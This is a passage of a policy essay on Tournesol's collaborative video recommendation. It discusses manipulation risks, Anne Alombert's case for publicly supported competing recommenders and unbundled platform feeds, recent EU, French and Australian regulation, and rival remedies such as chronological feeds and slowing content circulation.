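Low coverage also does less damage on Tournesol than on Community Notes. If Community Notes contributors can't agree on a correction, a false post appears without one, whereas YouTube just treats a video as before if Tournesol's contributors haven't judged it. Unjudged videos would be a much more serious problem if a platform replaced its own ranking with Tournesol's, because they would include nearly everything uploaded that day.

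Tournesol's resemblance to Community Notes is most worrying when it comes to manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of its choosing. The 20% quantile exposes Tournesol to the same tactic, and trust scores don't stop real people from organising. If six contributors decide a video's score, two more people with verified addresses who agree to vote it down make up a quarter of the voters.

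## Public support, access to the platforms and the judgement of critics

A collaborative recommender needs viewers as well as contributors, and YouTube decides what most viewers see. If each of the roughly 4,700 users of Tournesol's browser extension watched an hour of its recommendations every day, their total viewing would be less than a hundred-thousandth of what YouTube's recommendations accounted for in 2017. The extension does not work in YouTube's phone and television apps, and YouTube could break it by redesigning its home page.

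More volunteers would improve Tournesol's scores but would not remove this limit. In her March 2024 note for France's national digital council, Anne Alombert asks the state to remove it by supporting services like Tournesol and requiring the platforms to give them access.

### Many recommenders

Alombert thinks French politicians had the wrong priorities. Proposals at the time included banning smartphones in some public places and rationing each person's daily data. She asks whether a democracy should control its citizens' habits before it has tried to limit the power of the platforms. She doesn't expect much from moderation either, because the platforms carry it out themselves, and even if a government took over, citizens would still have no say.

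She cites Tournesol as empirical evidence that citizens can take over recommendation, though so far only a small, self-selected group has done so.

Alombert's plan also differs from Tournesol's in that she wants many recommenders to compete, each with its own published criteria, rather than one shared score. Political parties, newspapers, universities and groups of enthusiasts could run one. A jazz lover could follow the judgements of musicians, and journalists could rate videos according to their paper's editorial line. People would choose a recommender as they now choose between the right-wing *Le Figaro* and the left-wing *L'Humanité*, or they could alternate. They would know who was recommending a video and why, which Alombert considers essential to critical thinking.

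Users can already follow accounts they trust, but Alombert argues that the feed buries those accounts' posts under everything else. Creators also still have to use whatever format the platform ranks highly. If enough viewers used recommenders that favoured quality, creators would have more freedom to be original.

However, competition would weaken the 20% quantile, one of Tournesol's main safeguards. If *Le Figaro*'s readers ran their own copy of the system, the same rule would favour videos that nearly all *Le Figaro* readers like. Left-wing objections would no longer lower a video's score, because the people who hold them would be rating videos elsewhere.

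It is uncertain whether people would shut themselves off in this way. Claes, Wiard and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmes de recommandation et culture technique*, reviewed the research on "filter bubbles" and found mixed results. In experiments, people tended to pick articles from newspapers that shared their politics, but some also looked for other views. On Facebook, the algorithm reduced people's exposure to opposing opinions, but their choice of friends reduced it more. Many of the studies that found separate camps looked at American politics or contentious subjects, and one found that the polarisation soon disappeared on everyday topics. Competing recommenders therefore seem fairly safe for jazz or cooking and riskier for politics.

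### The comparison with public broadcasting

Alombert models the state's role on public radio and television. Private channels depend on audience figures and advertising, whereas public ones can broadcast a programme because it is good. She concedes that audience figures now matter a great deal to public channels too. She thinks collaborative recommendation could counterbalance the large platforms, much as public broadcasting counterbalances private channels.

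But she doesn't want the state to own networks or promote content that the government considers worthwhile. Citizens would choose the content, and the state would make a variety of recommenders possible by funding research at national and European level and bringing researchers, entrepreneurs and regulators together.

This kind of support already exists on a small scale in Belgium. The Brussels region's research agency funded the work of Claes and colleagues, and the public broadcaster RTBF gave them anonymised data from its streaming service, Auvio, for a study of alternative ways to recommend programmes.

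Public money could also pay for what Tournesol lacks most, a representative group of judges. If a randomly chosen panel of 50 people watched a 20-minute video at €15 an hour each, their judgements would cost about €250. Ten thousand such videos, roughly what Tournesol's volunteers added each year between 2022 and 2024, would cost €2.5 million before administration, which is very little for a national broadcaster.

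It is hard to award public money without letting the government indirectly choose the content. If a committee funds the recommenders it considers good, it influences what they promote. If funding depends on the number of users, recommenders have a reason to chase viewers, as the platforms do. Public broadcasters have faced both pressures for decades, so the problem is probably manageable, but having citizens do the rating won't remove it.

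### Opening the feed

Funding alone would leave the new recommenders outside the platforms. Alombert's second measure is therefore unbundling, a policy France has already applied to telephone lines. France Télécom, the former monopoly, owned the copper wires running into people's homes. Regulators made it open those wires to rivals, which could then offer services without laying their own.

On a social network, the platform would keep hosting the videos and accounts while an outside service decided their order. Alombert takes up the argument of Maria Luisa Stasi, of the free-speech organisation Article 19, who would also open other functions, such as moderation, to outsiders.

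Some smaller networks already allow this. Alombert points to Bluesky's custom feeds, which users can build with an outside tool called Skyfeed, and to Mastodon, a free and decentralised network. On Bluesky, the outside service sends back an ordered list of posts, and the app fetches and displays them. YouTube could similarly take a list from Tournesol. So the technology is not the main obstacle. But Bluesky chose to open its feeds, and we can't infer from its example how a company funded by advertising would behave if a law forced it to do the same.

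Tournesol would be easier to connect to the platforms than most rivals because it can rank videos without knowing what each viewer has watched. A new service that predicted engagement would use that information. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data firm exploited the Facebook data of 87 million people for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, shows the danger of sharing it. A law could reduce this danger by giving outside services access to the list of videos and a place in the feed, but not to personal histories.

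Alombert concedes that the platforms will resist, but points out that France Télécom resisted too. She also thinks the platforms could gain in the long run, because they would be more acceptable to the public, would no longer be responsible for every recommendation, and might receive compensation, as happens in telecommunications.

The comparison with telephones works least well for compensation. A rival operator can pay to use a copper wire because its customers pay a subscription, but a free, non-profit recommender has no such income. At an illustrative fee of €1 per user per month, a recommender with a million users would pay €12 million a year. If the fee had to cover the platform's lost advertising revenue, it would be highest for the recommenders that did most to reduce compulsive viewing. Alombert wants prices that small organisations can afford, which probably means that the state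 pays or the platform bears part of the loss.

She also concedes that new recommenders could copy the harmful ranking of the old ones. She proposes that governments penalise business models that exploit users' attention and data, and support recommenders that serve the public interest. These measures would help, but the need for them means that competition alone doesn't solve the problem. A regulator able to identify and penalise harmful ranking could act against YouTube's own algorithm without waiting for a rival to appear. Unbundling would still give viewers an alternative, which penalties can't do.

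### What the law requires

In March 2024 Alombert wrote that only one legal step remained before platforms had to open up. That step is a large one, because the EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, gives outsiders no right to supply a recommender of their own. The act obliges platforms to explain the main criteria of their ranking in their terms and conditions (Article 27). The largest must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38), but they design that version themselves. The act also gives regulators powers of investigation and opens some data to approved researchers.

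More recent measures mainly concern switching features off. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) was published, according to that post. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain breaches, and the rules would apply twelve months after the act entered into force.

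Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that the article mostly obliges companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered but rejected having these features off by default, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Among people in the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred having users turn these features on themselves. That group already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

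Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the likely result to cookie banners. Companies made the consent process needlessly difficult, and people's irritation with it became an argument against privacy law. Unbundling could go the same way. If YouTube's own ranking stayed on by default and users had to find a setting to replace it, most would probably never look. Another part of the proposed act might help by banning ten deceptive practices, including deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Repeatedly urging people to drop Tournesol and return to a platform's own feed would be very similar to the second of these.

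France has concentrated on children. In August 2026 the Constitutional Council struck down part of a law banning social media for under-15s (Lausson, 2026, *Le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux*). The government sent a new version to Brussels on 14 September. According to *Réseaux sociaux : comment Macron contourne la censure pour interdire les plateformes* (Journal de l'Economie, 2026), it targets addictive features instead of whole platforms, and parents could grant exceptions for those aged 13 to 15. This is a little closer to what Alombert wanted because it deals with how platforms work, but it only protects one age group from certain features and gives nobody a say in the ranking.

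Australia went further on 25 November, passing a law that requires social networks to let users turn off personalised algorithms, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, according to Garoscio (2026) in *Australie : une loi impose la désactivation des algorithmes personnalisés*. The law also makes platforms responsible for content that harms minors. Garoscio considers it stricter than the European rules, though the difference looks modest on the option to turn off algorithms, given what the Digital Services Act already requires of the largest platforms.

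### Objections and rival remedies

Searches turned up no review of *La dictature des algorithmes* that assesses whether its proposals are feasible. Tournesol has drawn some outside comment, including under the LessWrong post *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*. The commenter who saw the project as mainly technical had a point, and Alombert's note supplies much of the political argument it lacked. The other objection was that companies will refuse any reform that reduces engagement. That is a good argument for a legal duty, which doesn't depend on their goodwill. It also suggests that they would comply as grudgingly as the law allowed, with slow connections, hidden menus and warnings about unofficial feeds. A regulator would have to check how well access to the platforms worked in practice.

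#### Switching the ranking off

If ranking causes the harm, one could do without it. Under the Australian government's plan, "My Feed, My Way", users could keep the recommended feed or see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. This is attractive because nobody has to decide which videos are good or who should judge them, and a regulator can easily check whether the switch works.

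Daniel Angus, Jean Burgess and Amanda Third, three researchers in Australia, argue that a switch to turn off recommendation algorithms is the wrong remedy. Guillaud (2026) summarises their case in *L'interrupteur algorithmique, une fausse bonne idée ?*. Users would have to choose between a flawed selection and more content than they could look through, which is the problem recommendation exists to solve. In their view, the harm comes from what the ranking is designed to achieve and whose interests it serves, which a switch would not change.

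The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues gives each side some support, since the chronological feed contained less political anger than Twitter's own selection, but still a lot. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post constantly, and it can't show people a neglected subject unless they already follow someone who covers it. Tournesol is meant to bring such subjects to new people, so a better ranking suits its purpose more than no ranking.

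According to Guillaud, the same researchers point out that there is no single algorithm to switch off, because recommendation is linked to the systems that detect spam and demote or remove harmful posts. This complicates unbundling, since an outside recommender that replaced the platform's ranking might lose some of that protection. Alombert would leave platforms responsible for removing illegal content, but much spam and dangerous advice is legal. Tournesol is less exposed than most recommenders because it recommends only videos that several people have compared. A recommender that tried to cover everything uploaded that day would need its own defences against spam and harmful posts.

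#### Slowing everything down

Dominique Boullier, a sociologist and emeritus professor at Sciences Po in Paris, blames the speed of social media more than its selection of content. In *Comment sortir de l'emprise des réseaux sociaux*, Boullier (2020) accepts that people have always tried to influence one another, but argues that the pace has changed. He dates the turning point to 2009, when Twitter introduced the retweet button. In his view, constant alerts have since trained people to give intense attention for very short periods, but debate and democracy require time for people to revise their first beliefs. Different groups may follow different subjects, but at the same pace.

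He compares the effect to global warming and is impatient with advice to log off, which he likens to telling people to turn off the tap while they brush their teeth. He would first slow the circulation of content and then break up the platforms, though he admits that "break them up" is too simple a slogan for companies that trade in attention and data. Unbundling is milder than his second step because it separates one function without breaking up the company.

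If Boullier is right, a better ranking solves only part of the problem. A feed full of excellent videos could still interrupt people all day. Slowing the spread of posts by limiting resharing also avoids the hardest question about Tournesol, whose judgement should count, because the limit applies to good and bad posts alike.

Slowing the feed would hold back worthwhile waves of attention along with harmful ones. Boullier's own examples of sudden worldwide waves include #MeToo, which many people would be sorry to have slowed. A slower feed also wouldn't promote an important report that nobody was sharing. Tournesol's supporters can add that their method is already too slow for a rumour to spread quickly through it.

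The two approaches are more compatible than their supporters' diagnoses suggest. If posts spread more slowly, Community Notes would reach more of the posts' readers in time, and a collaborative recommender would have more time to gather judgements on the day's news. Speed may also become a bigger problem. According to a review of Boullier's 2025 book *Déshumanités numériques* in La Vie des idées (2026), language models had made further giant leaps in the ten months since it came out, and a law that takes years to pass has to fit the platforms as they are by then.
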